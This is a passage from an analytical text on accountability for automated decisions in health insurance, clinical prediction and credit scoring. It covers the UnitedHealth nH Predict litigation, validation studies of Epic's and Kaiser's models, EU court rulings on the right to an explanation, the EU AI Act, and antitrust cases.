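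UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (February 2026) gives the company's account of its process. About 2,000 care coordinators, mostly working on stays already under way, talk to patients and nursing homes. They are licensed professionals such as nurses and physical therapists, and they may approve care but not deny it. A coordinator who can't establish that care is necessary refers the case to one of about 122 doctors, who decides it under Medicare's criteria "without relying on nH Predict." The nH Predict model estimates a patient's length of stay, how far she will recover and how much help she will need at home. Coordinators use it to plan her discharge and to help choose when to review her case. UnitedHealth says coordinators set the schedule by their own clinical judgment and stopped using the model for prior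 approvals in May 2023.

Even if all of this is accurate, the model can affect how many people lose coverage without the doctors ever seeing its prediction. An insurer is most likely to end a stay when it reviews one, and the prediction helps determine when reviews happen. Suppose a patient needs 40 days, and at each review there is a 5% chance that a careful doctor wrongly ends her stay. If the model predicts 15 days and weekly reviews follow, she is reviewed on days 15, 22, 29 and 36, and the chance of at least one wrong decision is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. If the model predicts 29 days, she has two reviews and the chance is about 10%.

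The coordinators' limited authority should protect patients, because a coordinator can approve care alone but must refer a case to a second person for a denial. The length-of-stay targets that Ross and Herman reported weaken this protection, since a coordinator who is over her target has a reason to refer more cases. UnitedHealth Group denied the complaint's paragraph about the 1% target in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026). That paragraph also alleges that UnitedHealth punished staff for departing from the model regardless of the patient's condition, so the denial may not mean that the target never existed.

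The best public evidence of a change in UnitedHealthcare's denials is the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' 2024 report. The insurer's denial rate for post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) rose from 10.9% of requests in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, when it was about three times the rate for all requests. UnitedHealthcare took on NaviHealth's staff and procedures along with its model, so these figures don't isolate the model's effect. It is also unclear whether ownership caused the increase, because Humana, which hired NaviHealth without owning it, denied post-acute requests at more than 16 times its overall rate in 2022.

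### Which claims survived

The plaintiffs sued in November 2023 and made several claims under state law, including unjust enrichment and insurance bad faith. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of them because the Medicare Act overrides state law on much of what a Medicare Advantage insurer does. He let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith implied in a contract continue. UnitedHealthcare's plan documents promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide claims, and the plaintiffs can argue that the company broke this promise by using AI.

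The case will therefore depend on who decided to deny care, and a court can answer that without working out whether Lokken needed more therapy. Either side could win whether most of the denials were medically right or wrong, so a verdict won't establish an error rate.

UnitedHealth asked to limit the first stage of document disclosure to whether it had used nH Predict in place of doctors on the named plaintiffs' claims. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused. Her *Order* of March 9, 2026 (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota) settled most of the remaining disputes.

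| Subject | UnitedHealth must hand over | UnitedHealth may keep |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Documents on its design, goals, approval and use, and the names of its developers | Its data, rules and source code, and the medical guidelines behind it |
| Claims policy | Policies and staff training for nursing home claims since January 2017 | Policies for facilities where it doesn't use nH Predict |
| The NaviHealth purchase | Documents on post-acute claims and expected savings | General figures on value, revenue and profit |
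| Investigations | Government inquiries into its use of AI on post-acute claims | Internal inquiries into its other AI tools |
| Staff | Evaluations, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors since November 2017 | Disciplinary records of other NaviHealth employees |
| Oversight | Its AI Review Board's work on nH Predict, and the members' names | |

This is far more than any patient could get through an appeal. The documents on expected savings could show whether UnitedHealth bought NaviHealth to refuse more care, and the review board's papers could show whether anyone inside the company measured the model's errors. But Elkins ruled that the data and the code weren't relevant to the contract claims, which follows from the claims that remained in the case. Without them, the plaintiffs' experts can't rerun the model to find out why it gave a patient 15 days instead of 40.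 The documents also go to the plaintiffs' lawyers, not the public, and the court has already ruled on a request to keep material under seal.

UnitedHealth missed the original deadline of March 30. Hilton reports in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial docs* that the company cited the volume of records, which span nearly a decade. In May, Elkins granted another short extension.

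Since then the two sides have argued about damages. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs say that one measure of their losses is the extra premium members paid for a review process they didn't get. UnitedHealth sought to invoke the filed-rate doctrine, under which courts generally won't second-guess a price that a regulator has approved. Elkins allowed this on September 1 and gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to disclose their experts, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026). Damages based on premiums could go to every member of the class without a ruling on each denial. Without them, the plaintiffs would depend more on proving individual losses. The court had not yet certified a class when UnitedHealth filed its latest answer on September 4. The most recent entry on Georgetown Law's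 docket list is a scheduling order of September 18.

### Testing the 90% error rate

The plaintiffs cite a 90% error rate and an appeal rate of roughly 0.2%. Even if both figures were right, they would be almost no help in estimating how many denials were wrong.

Take 1,000 denials. If patients appeal 0.2% of them, there are two appeals, and a 90% success rate means an average of 1.8 reversals. If every unappealed denial was correct, only 1.8 of the 1,000 were wrong, or 0.18%. If every unappealed denial was wrong, the figure is 999.8, or 99.98%. In general, if patients appeal a share a of denials and win a share r of the appeals, the share of wrong denials lies between

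a × r and 1 − a × (1 − r)

The width of this range is 1 − a, the share of denials that nobody appealed. This is the selective labels problem again, with appealed denials in place of accepted loans.

| Figures used | Appealed | Reversed | Lowest possible share wrong | Highest possible share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plaintiffs' | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% | 99.98% |
| All Medicare Advantage insurers, 2023 | 12% | 80% | 9.6% | 97.6% |

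The plaintiffs' figures are also poorly supported. For the 0.2% appeal rate, they cite a KFF study of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act's marketplaces in 2021. Most people in those plans are under 65, and the study has no figures on nH Predict. The appeal rate for Medicare Advantage as a whole is about 60 times higher, but it covers all kinds of prior approval, and the rate for nursing home stays could be quite different.

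The plaintiffs cite no source for their claim that internal appeals or administrative law judges reverse over 90% of denials. They allege it "upon information and belief," a legal phrase for something a party believes but can't yet prove. If only 0.2% of patients appeal, this can't be true of all denials, so they presumably mean 90% of appealed denials. Their second figure, that appeals reverse over 80% of prior approval denials, comes from a statement by Senator Richard Blumenthal at a 2023 hearing and matches the KFF data. UnitedHealth replies that the 90% figure appears to describe the whole market, and denies that the 80% figure is true of its own denials.

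The success rate in the plaintiffs' own appeals was far below 90%. The first five people whose cases they describe, Lokken, Kell, Darlene Buckner, Carol Clemens and Frank Perry, received at least 11 appeal decisions and won two. This isn't a fair sample either, because someone who wins promptly and gets the care has less reason to sue.

A reversal doesn't always mean the first decision was wrong. The doctor may have sent better paperwork the second time, or the insurer may have conceded because the claim was too small to be worth contesting. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth usually concedes before administrative law judges so that no case reaches the Medicare Appeals Council and its system is never reviewed. UnitedHealth denies this. If the allegation is true, the reversal rate at that stage reflects the company's legal strategy as much as the medical merits of the claims.

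A failed appeal doesn't prove that the denial was right, either. An outside reviewer rejected Clemens's appeal in December 2023, when by her account she couldn't eat solid food or walk without help. She went home on January 3 and fell on January 6. Three days later she was in an emergency room with bleeding around the brain. She might have fallen in the nursing home too, but the reviewer couldn't consider the fall because it happened after the decision.

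The share of denials that are wrong differs from the model's error rate, because nH Predict also makes predictions for patients whose stays UnitedHealthcare pays for in full. If 1,000 predictions lead to 100 denials, 40 of them wrong, then 40% of the denials are wrong but only 4% of the predictions ended in a wrongful denial. A prediction can also be badly wrong without causing harm if the reviewer notices the error.

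### Who appeals

The reversal rate may be a poor guide to all denials, because patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal and their doctors are more likely to help them. This would make the unappealed denials sounder than the appealed ones.

Illness and isolation can keep patients with strong cases from appealing. In November 2023 a hospital case worker appealed for Buckner, who had just had open-heart surgery, and won the next day. When UnitedHealthcare refused Perry a place in a rehabilitation hospital, his wife, a physician, phoned to dispute the decision and eventually got the company to reverse it. A patient with a brain injury and no relatives may have a stronger case than Buckner or Perry and never file. Lokken's family could pay for care while they appealed, but a patient who can't pay has to leave the facility and then has less to gain from winning.

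Appeals are a weak deterrent to the insurer whichever effect is larger. At 2023 rates, they reverse about one denial in ten. An insurer that refuses 100 requests for $10,000 of care each will on average pay for about ten of them, or $100,000 of the $1 million at stake. A reversal usually costs it little beyond the care it should have paid for anyway. In terms of the decision threshold, appeals on this scale add little to the later cost of a wrong refusal.

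### A sample that would settle it

Someone would have to review denials that nobody appealed. An auditor could draw 400 of them at random and give the full medical records to independent clinicians, who would decide whether each patient met Medicare's criteria on the day of the denial. The clinicians shouldn't know what the insurer decided or what the model predicted, so the auditor would mix in some approved cases.

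Suppose they find that 30% of the 400 denials were wrong. If successful appeals mark the errors among the appealed denials, the share of all denials that were wrong is

0.12 × 80% + 0.88 × 30% = 36%

Reviewing a few hundred cases shrinks the range from 88 points to about eight, a margin of error of about four points either way. The auditor would want a separate sample for each insurer and type of care, since a national average could hide a bad record on nursing homes.

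In 2022, the inspector general of the US health department reported on a random sample of 250 prior approval requests that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers had denied in the first week of June 2019. Coding experts reviewed the files, and doctors examined the medical records in some cases. They found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. At that rate, about 416,000 of the 3.2 million denials in 2023 would have been wrong.

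This is a serious number of mistakes, but far below 90%. The figure can't be used to judge nH Predict, because the sample week came a month before NaviHealth started work for UnitedHealthcare and covered every kind of care. Repeating the study today for nursing home stays alone, with separate results for UnitedHealthcare, would be much more informative than anything the lawsuit is likely to produce.

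### What UnitedHealth has checked

UnitedHealth could examine what happens to patients after its denials without an inspector general. It has the files, and it usually learns what happened next because the hospital that treats a discharged patient bills her insurer. It could count how many patients went back to a hospital within 30 days of losing nursing home coverage and compare them with similar patients whose stays it extended.

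The company has published reviews of its practices after its chief executive, Stephen Hemsley, promised greater openness. The review released on November 12, 2026 examined how UnitedHealthcare writes the medical policies that guide coverage decisions, and found few faults. Parduhn (2026), in *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials*, notes that the review did not cover how the company applies those policies to the more than 48 million people in its plans.

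Writing and applying a policy can go wrong separately. The patients in the Lokken case object that nobody applied Medicare's public criteria for nursing home care to them. They don't object to the criteria themselves, and a review of the written policies would have found nothing wrong in any of their cases.

UnitedHealth shareholders make a more serious charge, that the company closed an internal audit and that Hemsley backed the decision. Potter (2026), in *UnitedHealth Shareholder Lawsuit*, reports that the audit had found $200 million in unsupported Medicare diagnoses. The plaintiffs, a Swedish asset manager and Rhode Island's public pension fund, together hold well over $100 million of UnitedHealth stock and are suing on the company's behalf. They spent about a year fighting for access to internal records before amending their complaint in August 2026, so the allegation may rest on more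 than press reports. It is still an allegation, and Potter is a longstanding critic of the industry.

That audit concerned payments from the government, not refusals of care. But an audit of how the company applies its policies could also cost it money, because it would probably uncover care that the company owes. The review UnitedHealth published did not carry that risk.

### Rules that require a person to decide

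Regulators have mostly tried to prevent wrong denials by requiring a human decision. Under the federal rules for Medicare Advantage, a doctor or another health professional with suitable expertise must review a request before an insurer refuses it as medically unnecessary. In April 2023 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services added that insurers must follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria and consider each patient's circumstances. The agency explained in 2024 that insurers may use an algorithm to help decide coverage, but can't end nursing home care based on a predicted length of stay alone and must reassess the patient first.

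California went further with SB 1120, in force since January 2025. The law bars AI tools from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity, a decision that only a licensed physician or another qualified professional can make. Insurers must make sure that a tool considers the patient's own medical history and doesn't rely only on group data, and they must let the state inspect it. The law probably does little for people in Medicare Advantage, because federal law overrides most state regulation of those plans.

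These rules determine who signs a denial, but not how long that person looks at the file or what information she has. UnitedHealth says doctors made every denial. If so, it met the basic federal requirement throughout. Cigna, another large insurer, faces a lawsuit over a system called PxDx. According to Potter, the plaintiffs allege that it let Cigna's doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second. A doctor working at that speed would formally make each decision but exercise very little judgment.

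The evidence on whether reviewers overrule nH Predict is poor. The 1% target suggests that departures from its predictions were small, since 1% of a 15-day stay is less than four hours. But stays longer and shorter than predicted could cancel out across a coordinator's patients. The NaviHealth doctors who overruled their colleagues in 2021 did so to deny care that the staff had recommended for patients on intravenous antibiotics. UnitedHealth could publish how often its doctors approve days beyond the predicted date, but a low rate would be ambiguous, because the doctors may be trusting the model blindly or may have checked it and found it right.

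One experiment could show whether UnitedHealth's doctors follow the model. The company could take closed files, move the predicted discharge date earlier in a random half of them, and ask its doctors to decide the cases again. If the doctors ignore the model, as the company maintains, they should end coverage equally often in both halves. If they follow it, the patients with earlier dates will lose coverage more often. UnitedHealth could run this test without anyone's permission because it owns the files and the model and employs the doctors. The plaintiffs need the result more but could not run the test without the company's cooperation.

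## Tracing and repairing faults: one owner or a chain of suppliers

A test like the one suggested for UnitedHealth's doctors would be harder to run if the files, the model and the staff belonged to different firms. Each firm would need the others' cooperation, and a fault in one firm's product might first show up in another's. A single owner should therefore find faults more easily, but it may have less reason to disclose them.

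### Four responses to harm

Hopkins and colleagues distinguish four responses to harm from an AI system:

- Recourse stops the harm. Either the firm responsible or the injured party can do this, for instance by switching off a faulty tool.
- Repair corrects the harm and tries to return the injured party to its earlier position.
- Reparation compensates for the harm, through damages, a refund or a discount.
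- Prevention reduces the harm before it happens.

All four responses require someone to recognize the harm first. The law, the technology and the parties' resources must also allow the response, and everyone whose cooperation it needs must agree or face pressure they can't resist. A hospital might know exactly which model is failing and still be unable to make the supplier fix it.

### A speech model and a sepsis warning

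Hopkins and colleagues apply these ideas to a hypothetical case about sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages organs and requires quick treatment. One firm runs hospitals' electronic records. Another sells a speech-to-text model that adds doctors' dictated notes to those records. A third sells a model that reads the records and warns doctors which patients may have sepsis. The hospitals are trying out the sepsis model on short contracts, which they renew only if it performs well.

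The speech firm then releases an update that is better overall but worse at recognizing certain medical terms when spoken by doctors with certain accents. The errors enter the records, causing the sepsis model to underestimate some patients' risk. Doctors respond late, and several hospitals drop the sepsis tool. The speech firm may not know it caused this, and the sepsis firm may not know the speech firm exists.

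Such an update could pass the speech firm's own checks. Suppose it cuts the share of medical terms the model gets wrong from 5% to 3% for nine doctors in ten, but raises it to 10% for the tenth. The average error rate falls to 3.7%, so the update looks like an improvement.

The problem would also be hard to see in the sepsis tool's results. If the tool used to catch 60% of sepsis cases and now caught only 40% among the affected doctors' patients, who are a tenth of the total, its overall rate would fall to 58%. A hospital with 100 sepsis cases a month would expect the tool to catch 58 instead of 60, but chance typically moves that number by about five. Across 100 such hospitals, the expected total would fall from 6,000 to 5,800, and chance typically moves it by only about 50. The sepsis firm could therefore detect a fault that no single hospital would notice, but only if its customers reported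 which patients turned out to have sepsis.

### Who can fix it

Hopkins and colleagues compare three ways of organizing this market. In the first, one firm owns the records system and both models, and competes with other firms that do the same. In the second, one firm supplies all the models while the records system stays independent. In the third, many small firms compete at every stage. The table gives their assessment, with the hospital's position in the first three rows and the suppliers' in the last.

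| Response | One owner | One supplier of all the models | Many independent firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recourse | The hospital can stop using the sepsis tool but may have to keep paying for it; changing owner is expensive | The hospital may have to give up the speech model as well | The hospital can switch at once, but the new sepsis tool may depend on the same speech model |
| Repair | The owner can compare versions and fix the faulty one | The supplier can do the same but needs more pressure to act | Possible only if the sepsis firm can work around the speech model |
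| Reparation | Possible in court, though the hospital can't see inside the system | Possible in court, but the hospital has little bargaining power | Refunds are easier to get; a lawsuit depends on finding the firm at fault |
| Prevention | The owner can test and stage updates by itself | The supplier needs the records firm's cooperation | The firms have to agree on standards |

Their strongest argument for a single owner is that it can repair a fault before understanding the cause. It can run the old speech model in some hospitals and the new one in others, see which group gets worse sepsis warnings, and go back to the old model if the new one does worse. In a separated chain, the speech firm holds both versions and the sepsis firm holds the warnings, so neither can run this test alone.

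The owner decides what to repair, however, and its priorities may differ from its customers'. A fault that affects a few doctors at a few hospitals is unlikely to be repaired first unless many patients suffer or a regulator intervenes. The owner also has little incentive to admit fault or pay compensation, and can suggest that a hospital set the system up badly. The hospital would have trouble proving otherwise, because the owner holds the evidence.

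Using one supplier for all the models has an advantage over single ownership because an independent records firm sits between the models and the hospital. The firm can see when a model's output changes and what happens to patients afterward, so it could detect the fault and warn everyone else. But it can't change the models, and it has to be willing to monitor them. Hopkins and colleagues suspect that its first priority would be to avoid liability for other firms' failures.

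Their conclusions on compensation are less clear. In their table, liability is provable against a single owner because a hospital can compare it with rival integrated firms, but their text emphasizes the barriers to proving it. Both could be right, because a hospital suing one owner knows whom to sue but has to get the evidence from the defendant. The plaintiffs in the Lokken case were still waiting for many of UnitedHealth's documents more than two years after they sued.

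Hopkins and colleagues use a hypothetical case and did no interviews, surveys or fieldwork, so their paper shows what each arrangement makes possible but not how often firms behave this way. Their comparison also changes the level of competition along with the degree of integration. Hospitals do well with many independent firms mainly because those firms compete, and they would have much less power in a separated chain with a single dominant speech firm. The hospital is a customer in all three arrangements. A firm that also employed the doctors would have more control over errors, and nobody outside it would be in the hospital's position.

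### A customer tests its vendor's model

Epic Systems, an American health software company, comes close to the single owner in the hypothetical case. It sells electronic records systems and in 2018 released a sepsis model to run inside them. But the hospitals kept the authority to treat patients and the records of their outcomes.

Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, used those records to test the model. Their study, published in 2021 and described in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, covered 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019. The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. A model that guesses scores 0.5 and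 a perfect one scores 1. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but at Michigan it was 0.63.

Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of these involved sepsis, so it missed two-thirds of the cases and about 88% of its alerts were false. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had failed to give antibiotics in time, the group that stood to gain most from a warning.

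Much of the gap between the two AUC figures came from the choice of label. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognize sepsis. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one federal agencies use, and gave the model no credit for alerts that came after a clinician had intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on an imprecise definition. Obermeyer and colleagues found the same kind of fault in the health cost algorithm, also by using a customer's records.

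Doctors using the model were unlikely to discover this. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that they see alerts one patient at a time and so can't judge how a model performs across a population. Michigan could because it had the scores, the outcomes and a research department, and no reason to protect Epic's reputation. But hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model before anyone independent evaluated it. Customers separate from the vendor can check its claims, but each may assume that another has already done so.

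A test at one hospital can also mislead. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the original model produced AUCs from 0.47, worse than guessing, to 0.83, the top of Epic's range.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which addressed several of the criticisms and could be adjusted to each hospital's patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. They also ran the original version silently to compare the two on the same patients.

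| | Epic's reported AUC | AUC in customers' tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original version | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.63 at Michigan in 2018–19; 0.65 to 0.84 at the four systems |
| Second version | 0.83 to 0.86 | 0.82 to 0.92 at the four systems |

The second version did better at every site, and this time the vendor's figures proved accurate. But when Wong and colleagues set it to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 74% and 87% of the patients it flagged still didn't develop sepsis. The cutoff score needed to catch 60% was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a cutoff that suits one hospital could work badly at another. The results also leave out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available. Epic had recommended excluding them because early scores were unreliable. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending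 on the site, and the system can't help them, so its AUC overstates its usefulness.

Epic's repair also reached only some of its customers. In August 2025, three years after the new version came out, 95 health care organizations were using it and more than 100 still used the original. When the vendor and its customers are separate organizations, each customer has to decide to install the improved model, and some may not know that the old one performed poorly. A company that owns both the model and the hospitals can replace the old version everywhere.

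Several health systems can also compare rival vendors' models on the same patients. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* compared six tools that predict which hospital patients will deteriorate, using the same 362,926 patient visits. Epic's deterioration model did worse than the National Early Warning Score, a simple tally of vital signs that staff can work out by hand. At the high-risk cutoff, the National Early Warning Score typically gave eight hours' warning, compared with one hour for Epic's model.

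### An owner tests its own model

Kaiser Permanente insures patients and runs hospitals, including 21 that it owned in Northern California. Its researchers built their own model to predict when patients would deteriorate, the Advance Alert Monitor, from 649,418 hospital stays between 2010 and 2013. The model ran inside records software bought from Epic, so even this integrated firm depended on a supplier.

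Every hour the model estimated each patient's risk of dying on the ward or needing an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 12 hours, and it issued an alert if the estimate was 8% or more. In Kaiser's own validation, the model had an AUC of 0.82 and identified 49% of the patients who deteriorated, with about one new alert a day for every 35 patients.

These alerts went to specially trained nurses working remotely, not to hospital staff. The remote nurses read the patient's records first and, if necessary, called a rapid-response nurse on the ward, who assessed the patient and contacted the doctor. The doctor could then move the patient to intensive care or arrange palliative care. Kaiser designed this process to protect staff from alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore warnings that are usually false. An outside vendor could have sold Kaiser a similar model, but only Kaiser could create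 the nursing jobs and spread their cost across 21 hospitals.

After pilots at two hospitals, Kaiser introduced the program at the other 19 between August 2016 and February 2019. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared patients who reached the alert threshold at hospitals that had the program with similar patients at hospitals still waiting for it. The researchers calculated afterward which patients in the second group would have triggered an alert.

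| Within 30 days of an alert | With the program | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 15,487 | 28,462 |
| Patients who died | 15.8% | 20.4% |

After adjustment for differences between patients and for trends over time, patients in the program were 16% less likely to die within 30 days (95% confidence interval, 10% to 22%). Escobar and colleagues estimate that this prevented about 520 deaths a year (plausible range, 209 to 831). Patients who triggered no alert died at about the same rate with and without the program, so the extra attention to high-risk patients doesn't seem to have harmed the rest.

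The study was not randomized. Kaiser started with the three hospitals that had the most expected deaths and transfers, in random order, and scheduled the other 16 around the availability of its implementation teams. Escobar and colleagues say they had neither the technical means nor the organization's approval to randomize individual patients. Kaiser changed staffing and training along with the software. The researchers found no clear change in treatment that would explain the lower death rate, and they couldn't rule out a broader change in the hospitals' culture. An earlier randomized trial of automated alerts, by Kollef and colleagues, found shorter stays but no reduction in deaths, though it was much smaller.

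This problem is common in the field. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* (2023) assessed studies from five groups and found a moderate or serious risk of bias in all of them, because new training and procedures had come with the alerts. Kaiser Permanente (2020) credited its better outcomes partly to integrated systems and staff collaboration. If that is right, the results reflect what an integrated owner can do around a model more than the model itself, and a hospital that bought only the software shouldn't expect the same benefit.

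The Kaiser and Michigan studies measured different things, so they don't show that integrated firms build better models. Kaiser's AUC of 0.82 comes from the model's developer, as did the Epic figure that Michigan couldn't reproduce. But Kaiser also measured deaths, which don't depend on how anyone codes a diagnosis. It had a financial reason to do this work as well as a medical one, because the program also reduced intensive care admissions and shortened stays, which saves money for an organization that pays for its members' care. UnitedHealth has the opposite incentive on nursing home denials, which save it money.

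Outside checks are harder for a model that its owner doesn't sell. The comparison of six tools in which Epic's model did poorly didn't include Kaiser's. If the performance of Kaiser's model had declined since 2019, Kaiser would be the first to know and could decide whether to publish that.

### When a score is the decision

If firms won't admit fault, the injured person may have to rely on the law to identify who owes an explanation. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people extra rights when a decision with serious consequences for them is based solely on automated processing, including the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved." In a chain of separate suppliers, the difficulty is determining which firm made the decision.

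*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case before the EU's Court of Justice, began when a lender refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told OQ her score and described its methods in general terms, but said the factors and their weights were trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

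The court saw that under this argument SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score to the borrower because it hadn't made the decision, and the lender generally couldn't explain it because it lacked the information. The court therefore ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that when a score was too low, the bank refused the loan in almost all cases.

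A firm in SCHUFA's position may then produce such scores only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorizes it, or the person has given explicit consent. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, the German court still had to decide whether OQ's score had played a determining role, whether one of these conditions was met and whether SCHUFA had met the GDPR's other requirements.

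The ruling gives a borrower whose score comes from a separate agency roughly the rights she would have against a lender that built its own scoring model, since that lender would both make the decision and know how the score worked. But it makes the agency's duties depend on its customers' behavior. If loan officers do weigh other evidence, the score may not count as the decision. An agency that wants to avoid these duties therefore benefits if its customers appear to exercise judgment, whether or not they do.

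The second case shows how hard it can be to obtain an explanation. A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain facts about her equal weight, and sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good. In October 2019 an Austrian court held that this explanation was insufficient. The agency supplied nothing more, but the authority responsible for enforcing the judgment declined to act, and CK went back to court.

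In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the firm actually applied. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula isn't enough. The court suggested that a firm could tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. For example, CK might learn that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two more years. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain the difference between the score it showed her and the assessment that led to the refusal.

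A firm that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must give that part to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, and the EU Court of Justice ruled that EU law doesn't allow this. The judgment came more than five years after CK had first won in Austria, and the court in Vienna still had to apply it. Few people would fight that long over a €10 contract, so the right to an explanation will probably do more good if firms explain decisions without a lawsuit.

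### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, assigns duties before anything goes wrong. Under the Act, a provider is a firm that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then sells it or puts it into use under its own name. The deployer is again the organization that uses the system. Most of the duties apply to high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness or set prices for life and health insurance.

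| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Manage risks, check the training data, document the system and assess whether it complies | Assign competent staff to oversee it; lenders and some others must also assess its effects on people's rights |
| Sharing information | Give deployers instructions that cover accuracy and known limits | Follow the instructions and make sure that any input data they control are suitable |
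| During use | Monitor performance | Monitor operation and keep the system's logs for at least six months |
| After a fault | Correct or withdraw the system; report serious incidents to the authorities | Suspend use if there is a serious risk; inform the provider and the authorities |
| Affected people | | Tell them about the system and, on request, explain its role in the decision |

These duties would have helped in the hypothetical sepsis case. The sepsis firm would have had to monitor its model after selling it, and hospitals that noticed a serious problem would have had to report it. The Act also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components, so that the provider can get the information it needs. The speech firm might fall outside this rule, because its model changed the records that the sepsis model read but wasn't a component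 of the sepsis model.

Under the EU AI Act, a deployer can become a provider by putting its own name on a high-risk system, modifying it substantially, or changing its purpose so that it becomes high-risk. All four health systems that tested Epic's second sepsis model had first adjusted it to their own patients. Such adjustments probably wouldn't make a hospital the provider if the vendor had planned for them when it assessed the system. A hospital that retrained the model in ways the vendor hadn't foreseen could take on the provider's duties, perhaps without realizing it.

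A firm that builds a high-risk system for its own use has the duties of both provider and deployer, so there is no argument about which company is responsible. But no second company has a record of what the firm knew. A bank that buys its scoring model receives the vendor's instructions and has to report serious problems back, so both companies have a record of what each knew. If the bank builds its own model, these reports stay inside the bank. The Act also lets providers of most listed systems, including credit scoring, assess their own compliance without an outside body. The bank would therefore judge its own model before using it, and no vendor or customer would be in a position to object. Regulators could still demand the bank's documents if they had a reason to.

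A refused borrower can ask the lender under the Act to explain what role the AI system played, and can ask the credit agency under the GDPR, as interpreted in the SCHUFA ruling, how it arrived at a decisive score. In a separated chain she may need both answers to find the mistake, while a customer of an integrated lender can put both questions to the same firm.

The EU has postponed the high-risk duties, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. A sepsis model would probably come under the later date if regulators treated it as a medical device. For now, a refused borrower has to rely on the GDPR rights that OQ and CK went to court over.

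## Owners that hold rivals' data or run rivals' markets: antitrust cases

Some integrated firms hold their competitors' records as well as their own, or run the market in which their competitors buy and sell. In three recent American antitrust cases involving such firms, the government asked for a stronger remedy than the judge chose. It wanted to block UnitedHealth's purchase of Change Healthcare, but the judge relied on a firewall, an internal rule that stops one unit of a firm from seeing data held by another. In the cases about Google's advertising technology and its search engine, the government wanted structural separation, a legal requirement that different firms own the two activities. Instead, the judge in the advertising case ordered Google to run its market by new rules, and the judge in the search case ordered it to share data with rivals.

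### Rival insurers' claims

Doctors usually send insurance claims through a clearinghouse, a company that carries electronic claims to insurers and returns their decisions. In January 2021 UnitedHealth Group agreed to pay about $13 billion for Change Healthcare, which ran the largest clearinghouse in the US. Change also sold ClaimsXten, a program that checks claims against an insurer's rules, with almost 70% of its market. UnitedHealth already owned UnitedHealthcare, the country's largest commercial insurer, and Optum, which ran medical practices and sold data services and software to other insurers. The Justice Department, New York and Minnesota sued to stop the purchase.

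Claims records reveal a lot about how an insurer works. A claim shows the employer, the diagnosis, the treatment and the billed amount. Once the insurer has decided the claim, the record can also show the discount it negotiated, the rules it applied and what it paid. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2022), just over half of all commercial medical claims touched Change's clearinghouse, and Change had the right to reuse about half of those for other purposes. By acquiring Change, UnitedHealth would gain rights over about a quarter of the country's commercial claims. The share was lower for UnitedHealthcare's main competitors, between 12% and 21%.

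The government predicted that Optum would gain access to rivals' claims data that it didn't already have, and would pass the data, or lessons drawn from them, to UnitedHealthcare. Rivals would expect UnitedHealthcare to copy their ideas, so they would invest less in new plans and cost controls, and competition for large employers' business would suffer. On this theory, fear of misuse could lead rivals to invest less even if UnitedHealth never misused the data.

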